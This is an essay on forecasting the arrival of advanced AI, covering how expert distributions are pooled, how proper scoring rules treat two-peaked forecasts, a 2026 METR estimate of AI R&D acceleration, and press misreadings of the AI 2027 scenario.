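These are good reasons to expect outcomes other than extinction and utopia. Whether they remove the peaks depends on how one measures value. If the best possible future is a million times better than a compromise, then on a scale from 0 to 100% the compromise is very close to extinction, and the distribution has two peaks again.

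### What a fair test would need

To find out whether individuals have two-peaked beliefs, a survey would have to let people enter a distribution with a gap without suggesting one. The roulette method allows gaps, but 20 chips are too few. Someone with a long, smooth tail might have only two chips left for the years from 2045 to 2100, and the empty boxes around them would look like gaps between peaks wherever the chips were placed. This would happen much less with 100 chips and a separate box for "never". The organizers could also ask the same people again a month later. A gap that someone believes in should reappear around the same dates, while an accidental one would probably move or vanish.

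To test whether people fall into two camps, survey organizers need a sample that wasn't selected for its opinions, and they need to ask everyone the same question in the same words. They should analyze the answers people gave instead of values from fitted curves, and choose the scale before seeing the results. They should then check whether a distribution with two peaks fits the answers much better than one with a single broad peak.

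The average curve for a group can't replace either test. Suppose a thousand forecasters each think AI is equally likely to arrive around an early date or around a date 16 years later, with a standard deviation of 3 years around each. Their early dates vary, with a standard deviation of 8 years. Averaging the forecasts widens each hump to a standard deviation of about 8.5 years. The humps are 16 years apart, which is less than twice 8.5, so the average has a single peak even though every individual forecast has two.

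### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

Pooling can also create two peaks even when no individual's distribution has them. Suppose two experts each have a normal distribution for the year some AI capability arrives. The early expert's is centered on 2029, with a standard deviation of 1 year, and the late expert's on 2045, with a standard deviation of 4 years.

One way to combine the two experts' forecasts is to average their probabilities for each date. This gives the same distribution as the two-regime date example, with two peaks and a gap between them. The other way is to average their dates for each probability. The early expert's 10% quantile is late 2027 and the late expert's is late 2039, so the pooled 10% quantile is late 2033. Doing this for every quantile gives another normal distribution, whose mean and standard deviation are the averages of the experts' own. It has one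 peak, at 2037, and a standard deviation of 2.5 years.

| | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Chance before 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early expert | late 2027 | 2029 | early 2030 | 98% |
| Late expert | late 2039 | 2045 | early 2050 | 0.02% |
| Average of probabilities | 2028 | 2032 | 2048 | 49% |
| Average of quantiles | late 2033 | 2037 | early 2040 | 0.8% |

Averaging the quantiles puts 80% of the probability between late 2033 and early 2040, a range that both experts consider unlikely. The late expert gives it an 11% chance, and the early expert gives it about one in a million.

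In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) explains how this happens. When people average probabilities, the variance has the same two parts as it did for regimes: 8.5 from the experts' own uncertainty and 64 from the distance between their forecasts. When they average quantiles, the variance can't exceed the first part, and the distance between the forecasts doesn't affect it. Here the variance is 6.25. If the late expert's forecast moved a century later, to 2145, the pooled forecast would center on 2087 and still have a standard deviation of 2.5 years.

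Averaging quantiles also thins the tails. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proves for a broad class of distributions that when one of two forecasts has a longer tail, the quantile average has a thinner tail than that forecast. Averaging probabilities keeps the longer tail but gives it less weight. In the example, the chance of arrival after the start of 2050 is 5.3% with averaged probabilities and about one in 10 million with averaged quantiles.

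### When the narrower answer is right

A good reason to consider averaging quantiles is that averaged probabilities are often too spread out. Suppose the cost of a building is the sum of labor and materials, which are independent and each have a standard deviation of $1 million. One expert learns the exact cost of labor and the other learns the exact cost of materials. Each expert's forecast then has a standard deviation of $1 million, which is correct given what that expert knows. But the average of their two estimates has a typical error of only $0.7 million, because it uses what both experts learned. Averaging their probabilities would typically give a standard deviation of about $1.2 million, and averaging their quantiles would give $1 million. Both are too wide, but the quantile average is closer to $0.7 million.

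*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) describes the assumption behind each method. Averaging probabilities treats the forecasts as alternative possible futures, so their disagreement is part of the uncertainty and should stay in the result. Averaging quantiles treats them as imperfect estimates of one correct distribution, so their disagreement is noise that should cancel out. Canceling makes sense when two thermometers in the same room read 20 and 22 degrees. It doesn't when two historians date an unsigned letter to different wars, because averaging their dates would place the letter in the peaceful years between, when it was probably not written.

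### The median of several curves

A third method takes the median of the experts' probabilities for each date. With only two experts the median is the same as the average, so the example needs a third. The median curve is then exactly the forecast of whichever expert the third agrees with. If the third expert switches from the early forecast to the late one, the pooled median moves by 16 years, and the pooled forecast has no second peak in either case. Averaging the probabilities would keep both peaks and change only their weights, from two to one in favor of early arrival to two to one against.

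The same thing would happen with 51 people in one camp and 50 in the other. A median limits the influence of a few extreme answers, but it can also hide the views of a large minority.

Taylor and Meng (2023) show in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* that the median of an odd number of forecasts is the same whether one takes it over probabilities or over dates. Adamczewski chose the median for the AI survey mainly for this reason, with "very low" confidence that it was an improvement. The median always gave a more concentrated forecast than averaging probabilities did. When answers cluster near 0 and near 100%, the median stays low while most answers are in the low cluster and rises quickly once they no longer are, whereas the average rises slowly through the middle.

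Averaging quantiles was impractical for that survey because the few people who entered enormous numbers of years pushed the average 50% date for automating all tasks 1,310 years into the future. The method also fails if anyone thinks the event may never happen. A forecaster who gives "never" a 20% chance has no 90% quantile, so the group has no average 90% quantile. Adamczewski couldn't use the geometric mean of odds either, because so many of the fitted probabilities were practically 0 or 1.

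### Which method predicts better

The main evidence for averaging quantiles comes from economics. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, compared the two methods on professional forecasts of US economic growth and inflation. Averaging quantiles did better, whether the averaged probabilities were too spread out or too narrow. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), Busetti found in 2017 that averaging quantiles also did better when the individual forecasts had large biases.

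Cooke reached the opposite conclusion after analyzing 49 studies in which experts gave quantiles for quantities from their own fields. The studies included 580 questions with known answers, so Cooke could apply the classical model's calibration test to each pooled forecast. A well-calibrated method should fail this test at the 5% level in two or three of the 49 studies. Averaging probabilities failed in 2 and averaging quantiles failed in 28. In 15 of those 28, a calibrated forecast would do as badly less than once in a thousand times. The quantile averages were more concentrated, and in that sense more informative, but they were often concentrated around the wrong values.

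Results from other fields are mixed. Taylor and Meng cite some studies of electricity prices in which one method did better, some in which the other did, and a study of wave heights in which the two did about equally well. They also compared the methods on forecasts of weekly Covid deaths, made one to four weeks ahead, for the United States as a whole, the 50 states and the District of Columbia.

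| Accuracy compared with averaging probabilities | National deaths | All 52 series |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging quantiles | 5.5% better | 5.0% worse |
| Median of the curves | 3.7% better | 1.9% better |
| Averaging probabilities without the outermost forecasts | 5.6% better | 2.8% better |

Other methods average the probabilities and then correct the width of the result. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) lists several. Taylor and Meng tried one, the beta-transformed pool, which was 14.6% better than plain averaging on national deaths but 1.4% worse across all the series.

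They propose averaging along sloping lines, a compromise between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles. This did slightly better than either method across the Covid series, but it can easily remove a second peak. The angle of the lines sets the method, with 90° equivalent to averaging probabilities and 0° to averaging quantiles. When they pool two normal curves three standard deviations apart, the result has two peaks only if the angle is above about 85°.

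None of this evidence comes from forecasts that closely resemble those about AI. The Covid forecasts covered only a few weeks, and the teams could compare their methods with new deaths every week. AI forecasts for 2045 won't resolve for decades, and those that assume no slowdown may never resolve. Howerton and colleagues discuss the same problem in public health, where modelers project the course of an epidemic under policies that governments may not adopt. When there is no track record, they recommend choosing a pooling method based on what the disagreement between forecasts represents.

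The AI Futures Project published three forecasts of the Automated Coder in August 2026, and averaging their quantiles gives nearly the same result as taking the median of each quantile. Averaging gives a median of December 2028 and a 90% quantile of spring 2050. Taking medians gives January 2029 and January 2050, which matches Halstead's forecast exactly. All three forecasters used the same model and assumed no slowdown, so it is reasonable to treat some of their disagreement as noise.

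A compromise date of 2037 is much less reasonable if the early and late experts disagree about, say, whether limits on computing power will stop AI progress around 2030. Learning the answer would move both experts towards the same end of the range, not towards the middle, so the group should average probabilities and accept a curve with two peaks. The same applies to someone who has read the adversarial collaboration and can't tell which side is right. If they give each side's median equal weight, their overall probability of catastrophe is about 10%, but their distribution over risk levels has two peaks, with half its weight at 20% and half at 0.12%.

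## How to score distributions and mixtures

No scoring rule can test those two peaks, because the catastrophe question will resolve only yes or no. Two peaks in a forecast of a date can be tested, because the capability arrives on a single day, which a rule can compare with the whole curve. Under any proper rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but the rules differ greatly in how much a forecaster loses by smoothing two peaks into one.

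### Four scoring rules

The logarithmic score, or log score, uses a single point of the forecast. If f is the forecaster's density and the event happens at date y, the penalty (also called the log loss) is

−ln f(y).

In the date example, the density at the 2029 peak is 0.20 per year, so arrival then gives a penalty of 1.6 nats. At the 2045 peak, the density is 0.05 and the penalty is 3.0 nats. Each halving of the density adds 0.69 nats. The penalty depends only on the density the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, a property called locality. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) cites proofs that this is the only smooth proper rule for continuous quantities with that property.

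The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the cumulative distribution F:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx,

where 1[y ≤ x] is 1 if the event has happened by date x and 0 if it hasn't. For each date x, the squared term is the Brier score on the event question "will it happen by x?", and the integral adds up these scores over all dates. The result is in years. For someone who names one date with certainty, it is simply the number of years by which they missed. The CRPS therefore rewards probability near the right date as well as on it.

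Waghmare and Ziegel give an equivalent form of the CRPS that is easier to calculate. It is the average distance between the forecast's dates and the actual date, minus half the average distance between two dates drawn at random from the forecast. In the date example, the subtracted part is 4.7 years whatever the actual date. If the capability arrives at the 2029 peak, the average distance between the forecast's dates and the actual date is 8.4 years, so the CRPS is 3.7.

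Many experts give only a few quantiles, and neither rule can score those without a fitted curve. Quantile loss scores one quantile at a time. If a forecaster gives date q as their quantile at level τ, the penalty is

τ × (y − q) if the event happens after q, and

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if it happens before.

A forecaster whose 90% quantile is 2048 gets a penalty of 9 if the capability arrives in 2058 but only 1 if it arrives in 2038. Moving the quantile a year later lowers the penalty by 0.9 if the capability arrives after it and raises the penalty by 0.1 if the capability arrives before it. This reduces the expected penalty until, by the forecaster's own estimate, the capability has a 90% chance of arriving before the quantile, so the forecaster does best by reporting their true 90% quantile.

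The interval score grades two quantiles together. For an interval from l to u that should contain the answer with probability 1 − α, the penalty is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the answer falls outside).

The interval score rewards narrow intervals, but only if they usually contain the answer. The 80% interval in the date example runs from about 2028 to 2048, and 2/α is 10. The penalty is 20 if the capability arrives in 2037 and 20 + 10 × 2 = 40 if it arrives in 2050. Only the ends of the interval enter the formula, so a forecaster gains nothing by showing a gap in the middle of the distribution.

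Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* how to combine several intervals into one score. The Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collects predictions of deaths and hospital admissions, asks each team for a median and 11 intervals. A weighted average of the interval scores and the error of the median comes very close to the CRPS. Organizers of AI surveys could use the same method to score the 10%, 50% and 90% dates that researchers give, without first fitting a gamma curve.

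### Two peaks or one

Suppose the two-regime belief in the date example is correct. The forecaster can publish it as is, or publish a single normal curve with the same mean (2037) and standard deviation (8.5 years). The table gives the penalty for each report, first for four possible arrival dates and then on average.

| Capability arrives | CRPS, two peaks | CRPS, one peak | Log loss, two peaks | Log loss, one peak |
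|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Early 2032 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| 2037 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| 2045 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Average under the belief | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

Smoothing away the peaks raises the expected CRPS by only 7%. It raises the expected log loss by 0.76 nats, which means that the honest report typically gives about twice as much density to what actually happens. (The single curve also wastes a tenth of its probability on dates before 2026. Cutting those off would close about 0.1 nats of the gap.)

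Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, give a formula that helps to explain the small CRPS penalty. If G is the correct cumulative distribution and F is the reported one,

expected CRPS = ∫ G(1 − G) dx + ∫ (F − G)² dx.

An honest forecaster can't avoid the first term, which is 4.71 years here. The second term is the penalty for reporting the wrong curve. The two cumulative curves are never more than 25 percentage points apart, so their squared gap is at most about 0.06, and the penalty adds up to only a third of a year. The densities differ far more. At the 2029 peak, the two-peaked density is nearly seven times as high as the single curve's.

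Reliably showing that the honest forecaster was better would take about three times as many independent questions like this one with the CRPS as with the log score.

In the row for early 2032, the two-peaked forecast has a lower, and therefore better, CRPS than at either peak, even though it all but rules out that date. Smith, Suckling and colleagues (2015), in *Towards improving the framework for probabilistic forecast evaluation*, show that a forecast always gets its best CRPS when the outcome falls at its median, even if the median lies in a gap between peaks. In their example, a forecast predicts strong wind from either the east or the west. If the day turns out calm, the forecast was badly wrong but gets its best possible CRPS.

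In the date example, the cumulative distribution stays close to 50% from 2031 to 2037. For any date in that period, the Brier score on "will it happen by then?" is about 0.25 whether the answer is yes or no. The total score is therefore nearly the same whether the event happens in 2031 or 2037.

Smith and colleagues go too far for some purposes when they conclude that people should interpret the CRPS with great caution, if they use it at all. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of how many hospital beds a region will need. One gives a 5% chance of needing more than 118 beds, and the other gives a 5% chance of needing more than 128. If the region needs 190, the 118-bed forecast has the better log score because its longer tail makes 190 slightly less implausible. The 128-bed forecast has the better weighted interval score, and a hospital that followed it would have had more beds ready.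 Near misses are useful to the hospital, but much less useful to someone trying to find out which of two theories about AI progress is right.

### The cost of ruling something out

The log score carries the opposite risk, because its penalty grows without limit as the density at the outcome approaches zero. A forecaster who drops the late regime and publishes only the normal curve around 2029 scores 0.69 nats better than the two-peaked forecast whenever the early regime is the real one. If the capability arrives in 2045 instead, the penalty is 129 nats, compared with 3 for the two-peaked forecast. The forecaster would need more than 180 early arrivals to offset that one miss, compared with three or four under the CRPS.

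Some people think such a large penalty is unreasonable. An insurance professional who co-wrote the wind example considers it desirable, because models that failed completely have been a major cause of financial trouble for insurers and banks.

Honest forecasters can reduce their largest penalties while adding little to the others. If the forecaster in the date example gives 10% of the weight to the broad single curve and 90% to the two peaks, the penalty is never more than 0.11 nats higher than with the two peaks alone. If a short slowdown delays the capability to early 2033, in the middle of the gap, the mixture lowers the penalty from 7.4 nats to 5.3.

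Capping the penalty is a worse solution. An American flu forecasting contest capped the log score's penalty at 10 nats, and Bracher and colleagues point out that a capped score is no longer proper. Under that cap, a forecaster who thinks an outcome has less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance can expect a better score by giving it zero and moving that probability elsewhere. For AI risks, those may be the outcomes people most need to hear about.

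The log score and the CRPS also treat overconfidence differently. Du compares two wrong forecasts of a normally distributed quantity, one too wide and the other too narrow by the same factor. The results for a factor of two are as follows.

| Reported standard deviation | Expected log loss | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.42 | 0.56 |
| Twice the correct value | 1.74 | 0.66 |
| Half the correct value | 2.23 | 0.61 |

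The narrow forecast does worse than the wide one under the log score but better under the CRPS. Experts' intervals are usually too narrow, so organizers who want to discourage that have a good reason to use the log score, at least alongside the CRPS.

Du adds that rankings under the log score don't depend on the scale. Switching from years to logarithms of years adds the same amount to everyone's log loss. Rankings under the CRPS can change, however. Suppose the capability arrives ten years from now, and two people had named single dates, 4 and 18 years away. The CRPS of a single date is just its error, so the first person wins if the organizers count years (an error of 6 against 8), and the second wins if they count logarithms of years (wrong by a factor of 2.5 against 1.8).

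### "Never" and "not yet"

The CRPS works only for forecasts with a finite mean, as Waghmare and Ziegel state, so it fails for anyone who thinks the event may never happen. If a forecaster gives "never" a 20% chance and the event does happen, that 20% adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the score for every later year, without limit. Organizers can stop the integral at a fixed horizon. If the event happens in 2050, the 20% adds two years to the score with a horizon of 2100 and six with a horizon of 2200. Because the horizon changes the score, organizers need to choose it before seeing any forecasts.

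For the log score, forecasters can treat "not before 2100" as one outcome with a single probability, so they don't have to spread that probability over later centuries. The median expert in the spring 2026 LEAP survey gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 20% chance of not arriving before 2100. If it doesn't arrive by then, the penalty is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.6 nats.

A tournament may also end before the answer is known. The organizers then know only that the date is later than the closing date, but they can score the probability each forecaster gave to that. Suppose the tournament for the date example closes at the start of 2031 and the capability hasn't arrived. The two-regime forecaster gave this a 51% chance, for a penalty of 0.67 nats. Someone who believed only in the early regime gave it 2.3%, for a penalty of 3.8 nats, and someone who believed only in the late regime has almost no penalty.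 The organizers can therefore learn something about all three forecasts without waiting until 2045. They could do much the same with the CRPS by adding up the Brier scores only for dates before 2031.

Forecasters who publish their regimes separately can also get two log scores. If everyone can tell which regime occurred, the total penalty is

−ln (probability of the regime) − ln (density of the date within the regime).

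If the early regime turns out to hold and the capability arrives at the 2029 peak, the score is 0.69 nats for the regime plus 0.92 for the date. The total of 1.61 is the same as for the two-peaked curve, but the separate parts show whether a forecaster was wrong about the regime or about the dates within it. When the regimes depend on a treaty, the regime score may be known decades before the date score.

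A more basic problem is that if AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. The forecaster in the risk example is therefore penalized only if there is no catastrophe. The Brier penalty in that case is p², so the best report is 0%, whatever the forecaster believes. This is worse than a conditional forecast going unscored because its condition fails, since honesty is still the best policy for that forecast.

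The 2022 existential-risk tournament rewarded people on its long-run questions for predicting what other forecasters would say, so answers could be scored within months. But someone who sees a second regime that most of the group has missed would get the best score by leaving it out of their forecast.

### Scoring the tails

People who worry mainly about one part of a distribution can give that part more weight. In a threshold-weighted CRPS, the organizers multiply the Brier score at each date by a weight w(x) before adding up:

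∫ w(x) × (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx.

Fixing the weights in advance keeps the rule proper. A government mainly concerned about very early arrival could count only dates before 2031. With that weighting, the two-peaked forecast in the date example has an expected score of 0.64 years and the single curve 0.77, so the penalty for smoothing rises from 7% to about 20%.

Scoring forecasts only on the cases where something extreme happened has a very different effect, although it seems similar. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and three forecasters. The first was well informed and knew part of what determined each outcome. The second knew only the long-run average. The third, the extremist, had the same information as the first but added 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes to every prediction.

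| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Well-informed | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall and the best one on the extreme cases. If the public pays attention to forecasts only after disasters, it pays to predict disaster every time. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma and give real cases of the pressure behind it. After the financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. In 2012, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison over the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. (The scientists were later acquitted.)

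The same thing can happen with event questions. In 1,000 situations like the risk example, a forecaster who always says 100% has an average Brier score of 0.81, against 0.15 for an honest forecaster who says 19%. If we score only the 190 catastrophes, the forecaster who always says 100% gets a perfect score of 0 and the honest forecaster gets 0.66. Scoring only the situations without a catastrophe would favor forecasters who always say 0%.

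Weighted rules avoid this because ordinary outcomes still count. Someone who puts too much probability on early dates scores worse when the capability arrives late. Weighting isn't always necessary, though. Lerch and colleagues find theoretical reasons to think that the ordinary log score is better at detecting which of two forecasts is more accurate, even when people care about the extremes.

### How Metaculus scores dates and numbers

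Metaculus, a public forecasting website with many questions about AI, bases its scores on the logarithm. One reason it gives is that forecasting "consequential tail events" is one of its main goals.

For a question about a date or a number, forecasters draw a density over a fixed range. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site takes the logarithm of the density at the outcome, and higher scores are better. A flat forecast has a density of about 1. The site adds a uniform density of 0.01 to every forecast, which limits the worst possible score, and doesn't allow densities above about 35. If the answer falls outside the range, the site scores only the total probability the forecaster put beyond that end, as it would for an event question. Forecasters can therefore give a single probability for "after 2100 or never".

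The Baseline score compares each forecast with a flat one, which scores 0. The lowest possible score is −230, which is 50 times the natural logarithm of 0.01. Suppose the question in the date example covers the 40 years from 2026 to 2066. The two-peaked forecast would score about +104 if the capability arrived in 2029, about +35 if it arrived in 2045, and about −170 if it arrived in early 2033, between the two peaks.

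Forecasters can update their forecasts while a question is open, and the site averages their scores over the question's whole planned duration. If the question resolves early, the remaining time scores zero. Someone who was right from the start about a ten-year question that resolves after one year therefore gets only a tenth of the credit.

The zeros prevent cheating, though they seem unfair to people who foresaw rapid progress. A question such as "will AI do this before 2036?" can resolve yes at any time but no only at the end. Without the zeros, forecasters could start close to 100%, since only their early forecasts would count if the question resolved yes quickly, and then lower their forecasts as the deadline approached.

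Metaculus tournaments use the Peer score, which is the average difference between one person's log score and everybody else's. Each person's prize is proportional to the square of their total score, and people with a negative total get nothing. Metaculus calls this essentially proper when there are enough independent questions. AI questions often aren't independent, because one burst of progress can resolve dozens of them in the same direction. Someone who exaggerates the chance of rapid progress on all of them can win a large prize if it happens and loses no money if it doesn't. Metaculus reduces this problem by giving less weight to highly correlated questions.

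### Checking a forecast early

Forecasters of distant events can also answer related questions that resolve soon. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 such questions from the 2022 existential-risk tournament. The participants underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters most of all, and AI models scored well above their forecasts on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters also gave the lower risk of extinction from AI. Their misses are a reason to trust that low figure less, but they don't show that it was wrong, since someone can underestimate how fast AI improves and still be right about how dangerous it is.

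A good score on short-run questions also doesn't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Nane and Cooke imagine two experts who each forecast rain on 1,000 days, using probabilities of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, each on 100 days. For the calibrated expert, it rains on 5% of the "5%" days, 15% of the "15%" days, and so on. For the other expert, it never rains on days with a forecast below 50% and always rains on the rest. The calibrated expert has a Brier score of 0.17 and the other has 0.08, where lower is better. The second expert separated wet days from dry ones perfectly but gave probabilities much too close to 50%. Organizers should therefore also check how often events at each stated probability happened.

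For quantities, the classical model's calibration test does the same job. Nane and Cooke also developed a version of the CRPS that uses only the percentile of the forecast at which each true answer fell, so scores for questions in years and in dollars can be compared. They warn that it can't detect a consistent error in one direction. An answer at the 80th percentile gets the same score as one at the 20th, so a forecaster for whom every answer fell at the 80th would score no worse than one for whom the answers were split evenly between the two. This is a serious weakness for AI questions, where many recent misses have underestimated the speed of progress.

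### The November 2026 surprise

The AI Futures Project's model forecasts when milestones will arrive, and it also gives a distribution for how much AI is speeding up AI progress in any month, so the model can be checked before any milestone arrives. One opportunity to check it came on November 5, 2026, when METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic.

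*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. 80% of a 90% increase is 72%, so AI alone would make the pace about 1.7 times as fast as before.

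Lifland and colleagues also used a figure of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast, Kokotajlo's, had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026.

One such surprise doesn't prove that a model is wrong. Even when a model is perfectly calibrated, outcomes fall in its top 4% once in every 25 independent checks, on average. If the group had checked ten separate quantities, there would be a 34% chance of at least one surprise this large on the high side. People are also more likely to write about a check that fails than about one that passes.

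How much the surprise should matter depends on what other models predicted. Suppose someone trusts the group's model with 80% probability and a faster rival with 20%. The rival had given a 30% chance to a speedup of 1.7 or more. After the surprise, the probability of the group's model is

(0.8 × 4%) / (0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 30%) = 35%.

If the rival had given only 8%, the group's model would still have a probability of 67%.

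The calculation assumes that the speedup was at least 1.7, but nobody measured that directly. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Different ways of analyzing the benchmark data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which by the same arithmetic would mean an AI-driven pace of only about 1.3. The company also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

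Suppose there is a 10% chance that an estimate like METR's would come out at 1.7 or more when the real figure was below 1.7. The chance of seeing such an estimate is then 13.6% under the group's model and 37% under the rival. Someone who started with 80% trust in the group's model should lower that to about 60%, instead of 35%.

I think the surprise is good evidence that the model underestimated how soon AI would speed up research, but weak evidence about which part of the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no strong conclusions. The under-4% figure also came directly from the model, before its authors made their usual adjustments, so it isn't a fair measure of how confident they were.

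### Grading points instead of distributions

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by superforecasters, the public, AI researchers and company leaders. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI researchers had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

Todd mostly graded point forecasts. He compared median forecasts with the results and checked whether the outcomes fell inside his own intervals, but didn't use a scoring rule. The superforecasters' median forecast for OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue by the end of 2026 was $90 billion, which proved too low when the companies passed $100 billion in July. A superforecaster with a median of $90 billion and an upper 90% quantile of $200 billion made a much smaller mistake than one with the same median and an upper quantile of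 $95 billion, but both look the same in a table of medians.

Counting how many outcomes fell inside the intervals, as Todd did for his own five forecasts, partly accounts for uncertainty but ignores the intervals' width. A forecaster who says that AI will score between 0 and 100% on a benchmark will always be right. The interval score would give that forecaster a penalty of 100 every time.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also compares medians with results, and is more favorable to the forecasters. The median forecast for a very hard mathematics benchmark was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The exception was a cybersecurity benchmark, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. The medians don't show how unsure the forecasters were, so we can't judge from them whether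 a miss of 12.6 points is large.

Grading single points also makes the best point to report depend on how the grader measures error, as with the choice of year in the date example.

| Year reported | Average error | Average squared error | Chance of arrival within a year either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 (highest peak) | 8.4 years | 137 | 34% |
| Early 2032 (median) | 8.0 years | 96 | 0.8% |
| 2037 (mean) | 8.0 years | 73 | 1.4% |

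If the grader uses average absolute error, the median scores best, though barely. The mean scores best under squared error, and the highest peak scores best if the grader counts near-exact hits. People who don't know which measure the grader will use can't tell which number to report.

This matters for one of Todd's main comparisons. He calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts because events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in that scenario. But he notes that the scenario described what its authors thought was most likely, and that their median dates were later. A score based on those medians would therefore assess a slower forecast.

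One of Todd's own forecasts was a probability, so we can score it with a proper scoring rule. He gave a 7% chance that by December 2027 AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, and OpenAI published an AI's computer-checked solution to one in September 2026. His log loss is −ln 0.07 = 2.7 nats, compared with 0.7 for a 50% forecast and 4.6 for a 1% forecast. Todd calls his estimate "woefully off", but it scores better than a 1% forecast, and a table of yes-or-no predictions would have recorded both as "no".

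## How misread forecasts distort plans

Todd graded *AI 2027* by the dates in its story. Newspapers did the same with less care, and readers can easily check how wrong they were because the scenario's writers have published their beliefs at each stage.

### A scenario read as a prediction

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over its own development, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and, in one of two endings, it kills almost everyone in 2030. They called the scenario their best guess, but also "one of many possible futures". In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians had been somewhat later.

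AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives two of its authors' median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, where AGI means AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when drafting began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when the scenario came out | 2028 | 2031 |
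| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group started writing, but by publication both authors thought AGI was more likely to arrive after 2027 than by the end of that year. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

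AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's old model had. Several newspapers reported this as Kokotajlo backing down from a prophecy. The Guardian's story, which the Irish Examiner ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said he was rolling back "his timeline for AI doom". *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), an article in the business magazine Inc., claimed that he had predicted the end of the world for April 2027, but people survive until 2030 even in the worse ending of the AI 2027 scenario.

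The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* gave 2034 as the group's revised date for superintelligence, replacing 2027. A reader would infer a seven-year delay. The AI Futures Project explains that such comparisons set the old most likely year against the new model's output with every setting at its median. The settings were also Lifland's, though several articles attributed the result to Kokotajlo. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Lifland told AXRP that their most likely years had changed less than their medians, and that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

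A planner who read in the newspapers that an intelligence explosion would no longer happen in 2027 would have dropped a one in five chance of it from their plans. Ten months later, the same group published a forecast titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

The authors were partly responsible for the confusion. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post by one of them, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, but the post gives no probability for either date. Lifland concedes that the scenario's name led people to focus on the year more than the group had expected. Some corrections added to the confusion. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described 2027 as having been only a "central estimate", which most people would take to mean the median.

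One author later argued that a scenario can be set in the most likely year if that year falls roughly between the 15% and 85% quantiles and the authors are open about it. A reader replied that a later date would have been wiser, since many people will dismiss the whole subject if 2027 passes quietly. Another pointed out that it can be just as prudent to warn people about a serious risk that is less than 50% likely to come so soon. The author's range is a weak safeguard by itself. In the date example, it allows 2029, which is the 25% quantile, but also 2032 and 2037, which the forecaster nearly rules out. The main safeguard therefore has to be openness about the rest of the distribution.

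### The gap between two medians

Readers who know that a date is a median can still go wrong by subtracting one median from another. In the interview, Lifland's median was 2032 for the Automated Coder and 2035 for AI better than top experts at everything. (Both dates are from before the November 2026 update.) The median for the interval between the two milestones was about 1.25 years, not the three years that subtraction gives.

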